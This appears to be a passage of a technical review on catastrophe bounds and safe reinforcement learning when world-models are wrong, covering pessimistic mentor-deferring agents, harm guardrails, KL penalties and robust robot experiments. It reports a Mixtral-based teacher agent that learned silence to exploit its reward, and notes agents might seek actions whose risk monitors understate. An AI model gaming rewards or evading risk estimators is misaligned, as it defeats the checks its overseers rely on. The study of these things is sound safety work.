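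The guarantee does not limit how bad the remaining days can be. If the drone reaches its target with a probability of at least 99% on all but 5% of days, its overall probability of failure can be almost 6%, most of it from the days below the threshold. The guarantee also requires new days to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A planner who samples only in summer and flies in winter needs a separate bound on how much more common bad days become. If they can be up to four times as common, a 5% risk of a bad day can rise to 20%.

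## Catastrophe bounds for pessimistic agents that may have no correct world-model

The designers of a planner with a fixed uncertainty set have to decide in advance what might go wrong. An agent could instead learn from experience which models are plausible, assume the worst one is true, and let a human act whenever that model predicts disaster. Such an agent will probably never be the first to cause a given disaster, even if its designers never described it. The original theorem assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true model is one of those the agent considers. Without this assumption, protection is still possible against first-time disasters but not against repeated risks.

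### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent with a countable class of *world-models*. Each world-model gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the next action and everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a positive *prior* weight on every model. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the actual observation and reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get the *posterior* weights.

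The agent then chooses an action as follows.

1. It makes a shortlist of world-models, starting with the largest posterior weight and stopping when the total exceeds a level β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected return under the worst model on the shortlist.
3. It estimates what a mentor would earn. The mentor is a human or a policy known to be safe, and the agent also has a class of models of the mentor's behaviour. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the return.
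4. If the mentor's return exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, the mentor picks the action. The mentor also takes over if the worst-case return is zero.

Real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so a return of zero occurs only in the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero.

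### Why it avoids being the first to cause a disaster

In this theory an event E is a set of histories that end with an action, for example all those in which the robot has just driven onto the top step. The "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that, over its whole lifetime, the agent never makes E happen for the first time. (The mentor still might.) The bound is

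1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c is a constant that depends on E. If both are one in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires a shortlist that covers all but a hundred-millionth of the posterior weight.

The proof uses a modified copy of the true model that matches it until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. The constant c is the copy's prior weight divided by the true model's. Until E happens, both models assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays at c.

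The true model's weight is unlikely to fall far. Its reciprocal does not rise on average, so by Doob's inequality the probability that the reciprocal ever grows k-fold is at most 1/k. If β is close enough to 1, the copy therefore probably keeps enough weight to stay on the shortlist forever. While the copy is on the shortlist, any policy that causes E has a worst-case return of zero. The agent either finds a policy with a positive worst case or defers to the mentor.

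Doob's inequality applies only if the true model is in the class, because the reciprocal has the required property only if the data come from that model. If the true model is absent, w is zero and the bound is meaningless. The doctored copy also has to be in the class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a computer can run within certain time and memory limits, and by restricting E to events that a program can check within slightly tighter limits. Adding the check to the true model then gives another member of the class. The results on return and deferral also need the true world-model and the mentor's real policy to be in their respective classes.

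### A posterior that settles on the wrong model

Suppose the delivery robot's class contains just two models. With new tyres, a wheel slips on 20% of trips, and the hazard at the stairwell is one in a million per trip. With worn tyres, a wheel slips on 30% of trips, and the hazard is one in 100. In reality, the tyres are new but one wheel is loose. A wheel slips on 22% of trips, and the hazard is one in 100.

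The robot gives both models equal weight and starts on the long route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the short route is worth about 300 under the new-tyre model and 151 under the worn-tyre model, while the long route is worth 200. The robot therefore stays on the long route while the worn-tyre model is on its shortlist.

Every trip gives the robot more data about slipping. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.0012 per trip for the new-tyre model and 0.0162 for the worn-tyre model, so the log ratio of their weights shifts by 0.015 per trip towards the new-tyre model. If slips occur at exactly their true frequency, a robot with β = 0.999 drops the worn-tyre model after about 460 trips. Raising β to 0.999999 delays this only to about 920 trips. The robot then switches to the short route, where the predicted chance of a fall over a shift of 100 trips is one in 10,000 but the real chance is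 63%.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that, for independent data, if the true model is not among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from it. In the example, that divergence depends only on slipping, because the robot has no data about falls. A third model that included the loose wheel would have had about 77% of the weight after 1,000 trips, and the robot would have stayed away from the stairs.

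### Doctored copies without the truth

The robot can also avoid this mistake without a correct model. Suppose its class includes a modified copy of the new-tyre model in which the first trip past the stairwell ends all reward, and this copy starts with a thousandth of the original's weight. The two models make identical predictions on the long route, so the ratio of their weights stays the same there. A robot with β = 0.9995 can't leave both the copy and the worn-tyre model off its shortlist, so it doesn't take the short route until the mentor does.

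If each model has its own copy with at least a fraction c of the model's weight, the copies together always hold at least c/(1 + c) of the total weight. Any shortlist that holds more than 1/(1 + c) of the total must therefore include at least one copy, whatever the true model is.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a theorem of this kind. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent considers it possible that a reward could be as low as −L. It maximises its average return over all computable environments, and a mentor takes over whenever that average falls to −1 or below. For every environment, the average includes versions in which the reward drops to −L permanently once some simple event occurs. If the shortest program that recognises an event is K bits long and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never triggers that event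 before a mentor does.

Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment is in the mixture, but the proof of this safety result never uses its weight. Their results on performance do. For example, the expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w).

With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = one in a million, this bound is about 1.4 million steps, and with w = 0 it is infinite. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles both the required L and the bound. Lacking a correct world-model can therefore leave the agent permanently dependent on its mentor, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to be the first to cause a simple event.

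This protection ends once the mentor has driven past the stairwell without anything bad happening. The data then refute the copy, and the robot may take the short route on every trip, at a hazard of one in 100. For the theorem to cover a narrower event, such as passing the stairwell with a loose wheel, a program must be able to recognise that event from the robot's records, and the longer the program, the larger L has to be. The theorem also does not cover a fall that happens by chance after a familiar action.

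Ebtekar and Cohen list other drawbacks. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, it avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

Repeated risks require an estimate of the probability of harm each time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that averages this probability over all plausible explanations of the data. If two explanations fit equally well and only one predicts harm, a system that commits to a single explanation may fail to predict the harm. Averaging can still underestimate the probability of harm when the correct explanation has little weight.

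Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest probability of harm assigned by any theory on a shortlist. A theory makes the list if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the more probable theories. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm on the list is at least the true probability for every action at every time. The guardrail blocks an action when the highest probability on the list exceeds a threshold.

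The method was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines the average payouts, and the agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings. Each setting had 10,000 runs of up to 25 pulls. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was near 1, and at values in between the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the posterior. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. The test did not examine misspecification, because the true string was always one of the 1,024 the agent considered. In the tyre example, a guardrail with α = 0.00005 would drop the worn-tyre model after about 660 trips and let the robot pass the stairwell.

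No published catastrophe bound appears to cover a class of world-models that only approximates the truth. A crude bound follows if, for some model in the class, the ratio of true to predicted probability is at most M at each step. These ratios multiply over T steps, so the theorem's failure probability rises from δ to at most M^T · δ. Its limit on harm also rises by a factor of M.

For M = 1.01 and 1,000 steps, the factor is 21,000, as shown earlier, so a 99% guarantee needs δ to be about one in two million. The shortlist then has to include theories with so little weight that the guardrail would block nearly everything. In the tyre example, M is 1.11 for the worn-tyre model, so after 1,000 trips the factor is about 10⁴⁷ and the bound is useless.

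Faulty records create another kind of misspecification. One theory may predict actual harm while another predicts only recorded harm. Their predictions agree until the recording first fails, and after that the data wrongly favour the theory that predicts recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating interference with the records as a harm in itself, so that the agent tries to avoid even the first such interference.

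*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies a similar guardrail to a system that only makes predictions. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, compared with always abstaining. (An increase of 2.3 in log-odds makes a rare event about ten times as probable.) The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose use exceeds a safe limit even with the guardrail. The threshold has to be low enough to allow for estimation error. This allowance covers the error from lacking a correct model only if someone knows how large that error can be.

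### Asking for help without a world-model

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that Bayesian agents need a prior that contains the true world-model or an approximation of it, and must be able to compute their posterior. Their own agent has no world-model. At each step it sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. It never observes how risky its own actions were. They want the agent's total probability of catastrophe to approach the mentor's while the agent asks less and less often.

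This is impossible in general. Suppose the inputs are random points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most one in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in any other. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its average risk per step is only about one in 90,000, but its chance of surviving all million steps is less than one in 50,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

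To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume *local generalization*, meaning that if the agent copies what the mentor did in another state, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two states. Their algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, and asks for help if it has never seen the mentor take the predicted action in a nearby state. Learning to predict the mentor keeps mistakes infrequent, and each mistake adds little risk because the mentor has taken the same action nearby.

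In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that ruins its prospects early gets no credit for doing its best afterwards. The average shortfall per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help both tend to zero.

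Convergence is very slow when a state has many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the bound on excess risk shrinks as T^(−1/22). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 0.5 after a million steps and reaches 0.01 only after 10⁴⁴. The limit on the number of questions in the first million steps is about 530,000. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates barely improve on constant supervision, and suggest starting the agent with existing data.

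These theorems assume a correct class of mentor policies and a reliable measure of similarity instead of a correct world-model. The 2025 paper defends local generalization with the example of X-rays. A 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, and if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a better description of the state would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, but it needs exact distances between states. The paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

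Local generalization can fail when the description leaves out something the mentor responds to. Suppose the mentor takes the short route on dry days and the long route on wet days, but the robot doesn't record whether the floor is wet. After the robot asks once on a dry day, a wet day is at distance zero from that day, so the robot takes the short route without asking, with a 2% chance of a fall over the shift. No constant can satisfy local generalization here, and no policy based on the robot's records matches the mentor's.

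*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor. Its agent can follow a baseline policy or do nothing, and it does nothing when an input looks unfamiliar. This works only if doing nothing is safe, and it too relies on dangerous inputs looking different from familiar ones.

### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

Developers of language models often use a KL penalty to keep a trained policy close to a base policy that imitates people. This would be strong protection if the base policy were exactly the trusted human policy, because any action that people never take would carry an infinite penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how the protection weakens when the base policy is a Bayesian imitation.

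Suppose a trusted driver never takes a robot onto the stairs, but the imitator that learns from the driver gives that action a probability of one in 1,000. The KL divergence from the driver to the imitator is 0.001. If the robot is penalized for its KL divergence from the imitator, it receives no penalty for copying the imitator exactly. It then drives onto the stairs once in 1,000 trips, so its divergence from the driver is infinite. A robot that always drives onto the stairs receives a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

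Their main theorem uses doctored copies again. After any simple, unprecedented event, a Bayesian imitator has to allow for the possibility that people will now behave differently. For every model of human behaviour, its class contains a copy that acts the same until the event and then pursues the agent's reward. A copy with a little weight is enough to permit an action here, whereas in the pessimistic agent it was enough to rule one out. The KL divergence from the imitator needed for near-optimal reward-seeking is limited by the length of a short program, however many demonstrations the imitator has seen. More data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, which happens more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

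In an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher. They rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies and gave it a total KL budget of 10 or 20 per conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, since the student's empty replies counted as neutral. GPT-3.5 judged the base model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with this agent, and in 85% of comparisons with the agent that had a budget of 10. A budget of 10 allows any behaviour that the base model produces once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers are silent even that often. The silent agent exploited a simple behaviour to which the base model still assigned some probability, though the experiment involved no catastrophic outcomes.

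They considered limiting total variation instead and found it worse. Under that limit, even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise the flawed reward.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model on a shortlist assigns to it and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the demonstrator's real policy is on the shortlist, an action the demonstrator never takes gets probability zero, so the guarantee also needs realizability. For example, if the driver avoids the stairwell whenever a wheel sounds loose, but the robot has no microphone, every policy that fits the records may give the short route a positive probability on those days.

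*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee for an approximately correct class, although its class contains policies, not world-models. The learner sees an expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the states in the environment where it will run, which may differ from the training environment in any way. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small group of other fitting policies disagrees. With a suitably chosen group of 100, any given alternative is the first to disagree on at most about 1% of the observed runs.

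If the expert's policy is outside the class, the guarantee weakens gradually as the mismatch grows. But it limits only the average extra cost before stopping, and it assigns no cost to stopping. Rare disasters also require a lot of data. With a million candidate policies, limiting the extra risk to one in 10,000 takes on the order of a billion demonstrations.

### Can a broader class or a trusted mentor fill the gap?

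Cohen and Hutter address misspecification by including every computable world-model, which they think makes realizability an innocuous assumption. But if each extra bit of a model's description halves its prior weight, a true model that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the shortlist has to be correspondingly long. They reply that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time, which would raise the true model's weight. This helps rule out models that predict the mentor's trips badly, but if the mentor never goes to the stairwell, it can't change the relative weights of the true model and one that differs only about what happens there.

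No computer can run such an agent, so any real version will use a narrower class of models. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the shortlist with an ensemble of models, but are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, so that no single theory has to be right about the whole world, but they leave this as an open problem. They also warn that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the estimator understates, which would make the estimator's errors matter far more than their average size suggests.

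A mentor makes some of this easier, because keeping the robot off the stairs only requires the mentor to know one safe action at each moment, not every dangerous one. But all the guarantees are relative to what the mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor inherits the situation that earlier actions created. If the robot hands over control when it is already sliding towards the stairs, there may be no safe action left. The mentor may also succeed because of information the robot lacks. For example, a mentor who hears the loose wheel can slow down and pass the stairwell safely, and the robot may then treat the stairwell as safe at full speed.

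## Experiments with altered simulators and with real robots

When researchers train a policy in one simulator and run it in an altered one, its average cost often rises far above the budget. Robust training has roughly halved the excess in simulation, and one recent method kept the cost within budget on a model car and a four-legged robot. But nearly all these experiments measure average cost, and the hardware trials are too few to reveal a rare catastrophe.

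### Longer legs and heavier poles

Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier work on whether a policy still satisfies its constraints after the environment changes, though As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, credit Russel and colleagues with similar work in 2020. Mankowitz and colleagues used six tasks with simulated machines. In three, a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. In two, a two-legged robot must walk, and in one, a four-legged robot must walk. Each machine must also obey a rule, such as a speed limit for its joints. The allowed share of steps that break the rule is 0.115 for the cart, 0.1 for the two-legged robot and 0.7 for the four-legged one.

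The uncertainty set for each task contains three versions of the machine that differ in one physical property, such as the mass of the pole or the length of the thigh. The agent acts in only one of them, the nominal version. After each action, the simulator also computes the state that each of the other two would have reached. A robust agent estimates its return from the outcome with the lowest future return, and its cost from the outcome with the highest future cost. Mankowitz and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested it on nine new versions of the machine, or ten for the four-legged robot.

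The agents are built on two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The table gives averages over all tasks and test versions, and the maximum possible return is 1,000.

| Worst case used for | Return (D4PG) | Overshoot (D4PG) | Return (DMPO) | Overshoot (DMPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
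| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Guarding only the return raised it but hardly changed the overshoot, so an agent that performs well on an altered machine is not necessarily any better at satisfying its constraint there. Guarding the cost reduced the overshoot by more than a third without lowering the return in these tasks. The differences in return are less certain than those in overshoot. For D4PG, the best agent earned 61 points more than the non-robust one, but the reported spreads around the two averages are 78 and 93 points.

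An overshoot of 0.10 is still large relative to a budget of 0.1. The averages include the four-legged robot, whose overshoot can't exceed 0.3 because its budget is 0.7 and its cost is at most 1. On the other five tasks, the best agents' average overshoot must therefore have been between about 0.06 and 0.12 even after robust training, which is between half the budget and slightly more than all of it.

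Mankowitz and colleagues also started with non-robust agents that satisfied their constraints in ten tasks, then gradually altered the machines. As the changes grew, the return fell and the constraint overshoot rose. A designer who watched only the return would have noticed a problem here, but not with the robot at the stairwell. These machines violate their constraints on many ordinary time steps, and whatever makes a walking robot's joints move too fast probably also makes it walk badly.

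### How far the test machines were from the training machines

An appendix lists the values of each physical property, which makes it possible to check which tests went beyond the range covered in training.

| Property | Values in training | Values in the test | Beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart: joint damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 | 5 of 9 |
| Cart: slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 5 of 9 |
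| Cart: pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 5 of 9 |
| Two legs: thigh length | 0.17, 0.20, 0.225 | 0.148 to 0.21 | 5 of 9 |
| Two legs: torso length | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 9 of 9 |
| Four legs: shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 10 of 10 |

Of the 55 test values, 39 are beyond the training range, and the other 16 are between training values without matching any of them. Strictly speaking, every test machine was outside the uncertainty set, because the set contains only three versions. For example, a pole with a mass of 0.35 moves slightly differently from poles with masses of 0.2 and 0.5, so a worst-case guarantee for those two does not cover it.

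A policy that handles both of those poles should still handle the one in between, provided the cost-to-go changes smoothly with the mass. There is less reason to expect a policy to handle a torso of length 0.57, which is 68% longer than the longest in training. The overall averages mix these two kinds of test. On two of the cart tasks, the robust D4PG agent's advantage grew as the changes became larger.

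The set could also make the agents too cautious. Mankowitz and colleagues see a sign of this in the tests with altered thighs, where the robust DMPO agents kept their cost far below the budget. The agents therefore gave up more than they needed to in some tests and overran the budget in others, even though all the sets were built in the same way from three versions. Engineers commonly choose those versions by hand, relying on their knowledge of what is likely to change.

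### Tests against the worst model in the set

Robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO) is the 2024 algorithm whose violation bound shrinks with the square root of the step size. Three of its experiments use problems small enough for a computer to work with the worst model in a KL set, so the test model is inside the set by construction.

In one problem, a gambler bets on a coin that nominally lands heads 60% of the time. The set has a KL radius of 0.1, so it includes coins that land heads only about 38% of the time. RCPO met the constraint throughout training. An algorithm that ignored model error violated it, and so did one that guarded the reward but ignored the constraint. The results were the same on a small frozen lake with holes. In the third problem, a walk along a chain of 40 positions, all three algorithms met the constraint, but the one that ignored model error learned a policy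 with a lower reward.

These results confirm that the algorithm can do what its theorem describes when the theorem's main condition holds, but they are not evidence about misspecification. The fourth experiment might provide such evidence. A simulated robot collects green apples but may pick up only a limited amount of red fruit, and the test adds Gaussian noise to its environment. RCPO met the constraint and earned far more reward than two non-robust algorithms. The published set-up doesn't give the strength of the noise, so readers can't tell whether the noisy environment was inside the algorithm's uncertainty set.

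### Slips and stronger gravity

Ma and colleagues tested their algorithm, RRPO, on a grid of four rows and six columns with two routes to a target. The short route passes close to obstacles, and the long one avoids them. Every move succeeds in training, but the agent slips on 20% of moves in the test. The expected discounted number of collisions with obstacles or walls must stay below 0.2. RRPO learned the long route, while CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it is based on, learned the short one.

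Ma and colleagues' uncertainty set limits the square root of the sum of squared changes in the transition probabilities to a chosen radius. Taking 20% of the probability away from the intended move requires a radius of more than 0.2. They don't report the radius they used here, so the slippery grid may have been inside or outside the set. A set of this type can include slips, but a KL set around the training model can't, because that model gives slips probability zero.

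In the second test by Ma and colleagues, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each step on which its speed exceeds 0.06 adds a cost of 1, and the discounted total cost must not exceed 4. They trained the car with a gravity of 0.0025 and then raised gravity to 0.003. RRPO and CRPO both stayed within the cost limit under the original gravity, but RRPO had much lower costs than CRPO under the stronger gravity.

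Ma and colleagues call the stronger gravity the worst case, but it was almost certainly outside their set, which had a radius of only 0.0002. The car's motion is deterministic, so changing gravity moves all the probability from one next state to another nearby, which counts as a change of about 1.4. RRPO's success here is encouraging evidence of robustness outside the set, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Ma and colleagues picked the radius by hand from five candidates. Larger values made the policy too cautious, and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust policy. An engineer who has never seen the altered system couldn't choose the radius this way.

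A third experiment compares robust algorithms with each other on a simulated two-legged runner from Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 collection of test environments. The runner has to move fast within an energy budget. A robust algorithm that ignored the budget scored highest but went over budget. RRPO stayed within the budget and scored higher than the Lagrangian method of Wang and colleagues. This fits the finding that Lagrangian methods can miss the best policy, but the experiment covers only one task, with three training runs per algorithm. The uncertainty set had a radius of 0.001, and the results don't show how the runner's environment compares with it.

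### Training on many simulators at once

In robotics, the usual protection against simulator error is *domain randomization*. The engineer gives each simulated robot slightly different physical properties, such as friction, mass or motor strength, drawn at random from chosen ranges. The policy must do well on average across them. This is easy to add to existing training programs, and modern simulators can run thousands of variants in parallel.

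If the constraint also applies only on average, the policy can exceed its budget in many of the simulators. Suppose the delivery robot's budget is 10, and its cost is 2 on half of the simulated floors and 18 on the other half. The average is 10, but the robot's cost will be 18 on a real floor like those in the second half.

As and colleagues show that domain randomization can fail even if every simulator is almost right. In their example, one action can lead to a state that yields both reward and cost forever. Suppose the probability of reaching that state is 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality. If the budget allows exactly 0.51, the trained policy will take this action for its reward, and the real cost will exceed the budget. The excess is only about 2%, but adding more simulators with the same error can't remove it. Another action, whose real probability of reaching the state is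 0.51, would have been safe.

Their remedy, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions differ. At each step of training, several simulators with different physical properties start from the same state and take the same action. The penalty is the sum of the variances of the next state's coordinates across these simulators, multiplied by a weight λ. Any standard algorithm for constrained MDPs can then use the increased cost.

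For example, suppose the delivery robot brakes hard and four simulators predict that it will stop after 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres. The variance is 0.005, so with λ = 100 the penalty is 0.5. If the robot brakes gently and the simulators predict 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 metres, the penalty is 0.005. The policy learns to drive in ways that all the simulators can predict. In tests on a simulated cart and pole, the simulators generally disagreed more when the pushes were stronger, and disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference can decide which way it falls.

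The penalty depends on the square of the disagreement, whereas the Wasserstein bound on excess cost is proportional to the distance itself. Reducing the disagreement tenfold therefore reduces the penalty a hundredfold but the bound only tenfold. To connect the two, As and colleagues assume that the disagreement never falls below some minimum.

In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) instead put more weight on the possible transition models that would give the current policy higher costs or lower rewards. They prove that their method, RAMU, is equivalent to guarding against the worst case in an ambiguity set, much as optimizing CVaR is equivalent to guarding against the worst case in a likelihood-ratio set. RAMU needs data from only one simulator.

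As and colleagues compared these methods on six simulated tasks. In five of them, the test varied a physical property that was fixed in training, such as pole length or floor friction, so the altered machines were outside the range of the training simulators. The sixth task was a race car, and only its test simulator included the forces between tyres and road. SPiDR met its budget in all six tasks, and domain randomization met it in none. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the tasks with walking robots and the cart and pole, but on the race car only SPiDR met the budget.

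For the race car, As and colleagues randomized a throttle setting that determines how fast the car can go, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and finally between 0.1 and 0.9. Even with the widest range, the policy broke its constraint in the test simulator, because the training simulator lacked a force that no value of the throttle setting can supply.

### A model car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues then tested policies on hardware. In the first experiment, a remote-controlled car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy. Each policy had five trials. Policies trained with domain randomization met the cost budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it.

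SPiDR's car also earned a higher return. The other car often overshot the target because it was going too fast, so in this case caution improved both safety and performance. As and colleagues also tried training with a smaller budget and no penalty, as a designer might after calculating a safety margin. This lowered the real cost, but even with a budget of zero, the car broke the original limit because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the zero budget. A smaller budget also imposes the same caution everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate.

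The second experiment used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, which had to follow commands to walk and turn. Each step with any joint in the outer part of its range added a cost of 1, because large joint movements can make the legs collide. Each policy had ten trials with the same sequences of commands. Domain randomization again stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it on the robot, while SPiDR stayed within it in both. The two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the robot. The pattern was the same when As and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm.

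Robots trained with SPiDR completed every trial without falling. Those trained with RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. Ten trials can't produce a rate of 12%, so this figure must combine several policies. It could be six successes in 50 trials, with ten trials for each of five training runs.

This comparison is weaker evidence against RAMU than it appears, because As and colleagues used RAMU's default settings and trained it in a single nominal simulator, without domain randomization. They think this is the main reason it failed, and suggest that combining the two methods might work better. On this robot, a worst-case formulation did not make up for a lack of varied training data, but the comparison does not separate the effect of RAMU's treatment of risk from the effect of SPiDR's many simulators.

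SPiDR also had an advantage in the choice of λ. In their hardware experiments, As and colleagues followed the procedure they recommend, which is to start with a large λ on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The good balance of safety and performance in the published results is therefore partly due to measurements on the real robots. As and colleagues describe SPiDR as safe from the first deployment, but this holds only if the first λ is large enough, and choosing it requires some idea of how wrong the simulator is.

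No one knows the true transition probabilities of either real machine, so no one can say whether it was inside an uncertainty set. The hardware tests are valuable because the experimenters did not choose the model's errors, which include some that nobody thought of. But a success on one robot is hard to extend to another, because there is no measured distance between model and reality to compare.

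### Errors that every simulator shares

SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute for their distance from reality, so it can't detect an error that all the simulators share. Suppose the simulators vary the robot's mass and motors, but every simulated floor in the office building is dry, so the robot never slides on water. The penalty at the top of the stairwell will then be the same as anywhere else on the floor where the robot drives in the same way.

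As and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their theoretical bound on the distance between simulators and reality includes a mismatch term that does not shrink as the number of simulators grows. They also exclude the case where all the simulators predict exactly the same next state, because the variance would then be zero however wrong the simulators were.

The race car shows that SPiDR can work even when its training simulators share an error. All of them omitted the tyre forces, yet SPiDR kept the cost within budget both in the more realistic simulator and on the real car. This is probably because the simulators' predictions also differed more at high speed, when the missing forces matter most. By penalizing these differences, SPiDR slowed the car down and so reduced an error that its simulators could not represent. This depends on the unknown error being largest where the known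 uncertainties are also large, which is plausible for many mechanical errors but not for a common cause that blinds two sensors on a sunny day.

A penalty based on variance works especially poorly for rare events. Suppose every simulator gives the short route a hazard of one in 100,000 per trip, and the true hazard is one in 1,000. A fall moves the robot two metres from where it would otherwise have been, so the chance of a fall adds only about 0.00004 to the average variance. With λ = 100, the penalty is 0.004 per trip. Because a fall has a cost of 10,000, the true expected cost per trip is 9.9 higher than the simulators predict. To make up for that error, λ would have to be about 250,000, and the robot would then hardly brake at all.

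### What a run without failures can rule out

An average cost doesn't show how the cost varies from run to run, but experimenters can count falls, and there were none with SPiDR. What does that imply about the probability of a fall?

For a robot that has never fallen in n trips, the 95% upper limit of about 3/n is accurate only when n is large. For a handful of independent trials, the exact limit is the failure probability that would give n successes in a row only a 5% chance:

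p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Ten successful trials are therefore consistent with a robot that falls in a quarter of its runs. A robot with a 10% risk of falling would complete ten trials without a fall 35% of the time, and one with a 0.1% risk would do so 99% of the time, so ten trials hardly distinguish between them. If SPiDR completed 50 trials with five separately trained policies, the limit of 5.8% applies to their average, and one of the five could still be considerably worse. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

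Small experiments can detect large differences. If SPiDR's true success rate had been 12%, like RAMU's, the chance of ten successes in a row would have been about six in ten billion. Ten trials are also enough to show that a policy's average cost is several times its budget, as long as the cost arises on many ordinary steps. Together with the tests in altered simulators, the hardware results are strong evidence that a policy can meet a cost budget in training and exceed it elsewhere.

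These experiments provide much less evidence about a rare catastrophe. Even if an experimenter builds an altered simulator in which a common cause sometimes makes both of the delivery robot's sensors fail together, the tests may not include a fall. If the robot falls in 1% of runs of 1,000 trips, and the experimenter trains five policies and runs each once in each of ten altered buildings, there is about a 60% chance that no robot falls in any of the 50 runs. The results table would then show a perfect return and no violations.

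Simulated trials take little time, so an experimenter could run many more. As and colleagues can train a policy on 200 million simulated steps in less than an hour with a single graphics card, and that many steps would make 200,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If none ended in a fall, the upper limit on the chance of a fall would be about 1.5 in 100,000 per episode. But, as with the scenario approach, the limit would hold only for the system that supplied the samples, which here is the simulator.

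## Testing and monitoring with data from the real system

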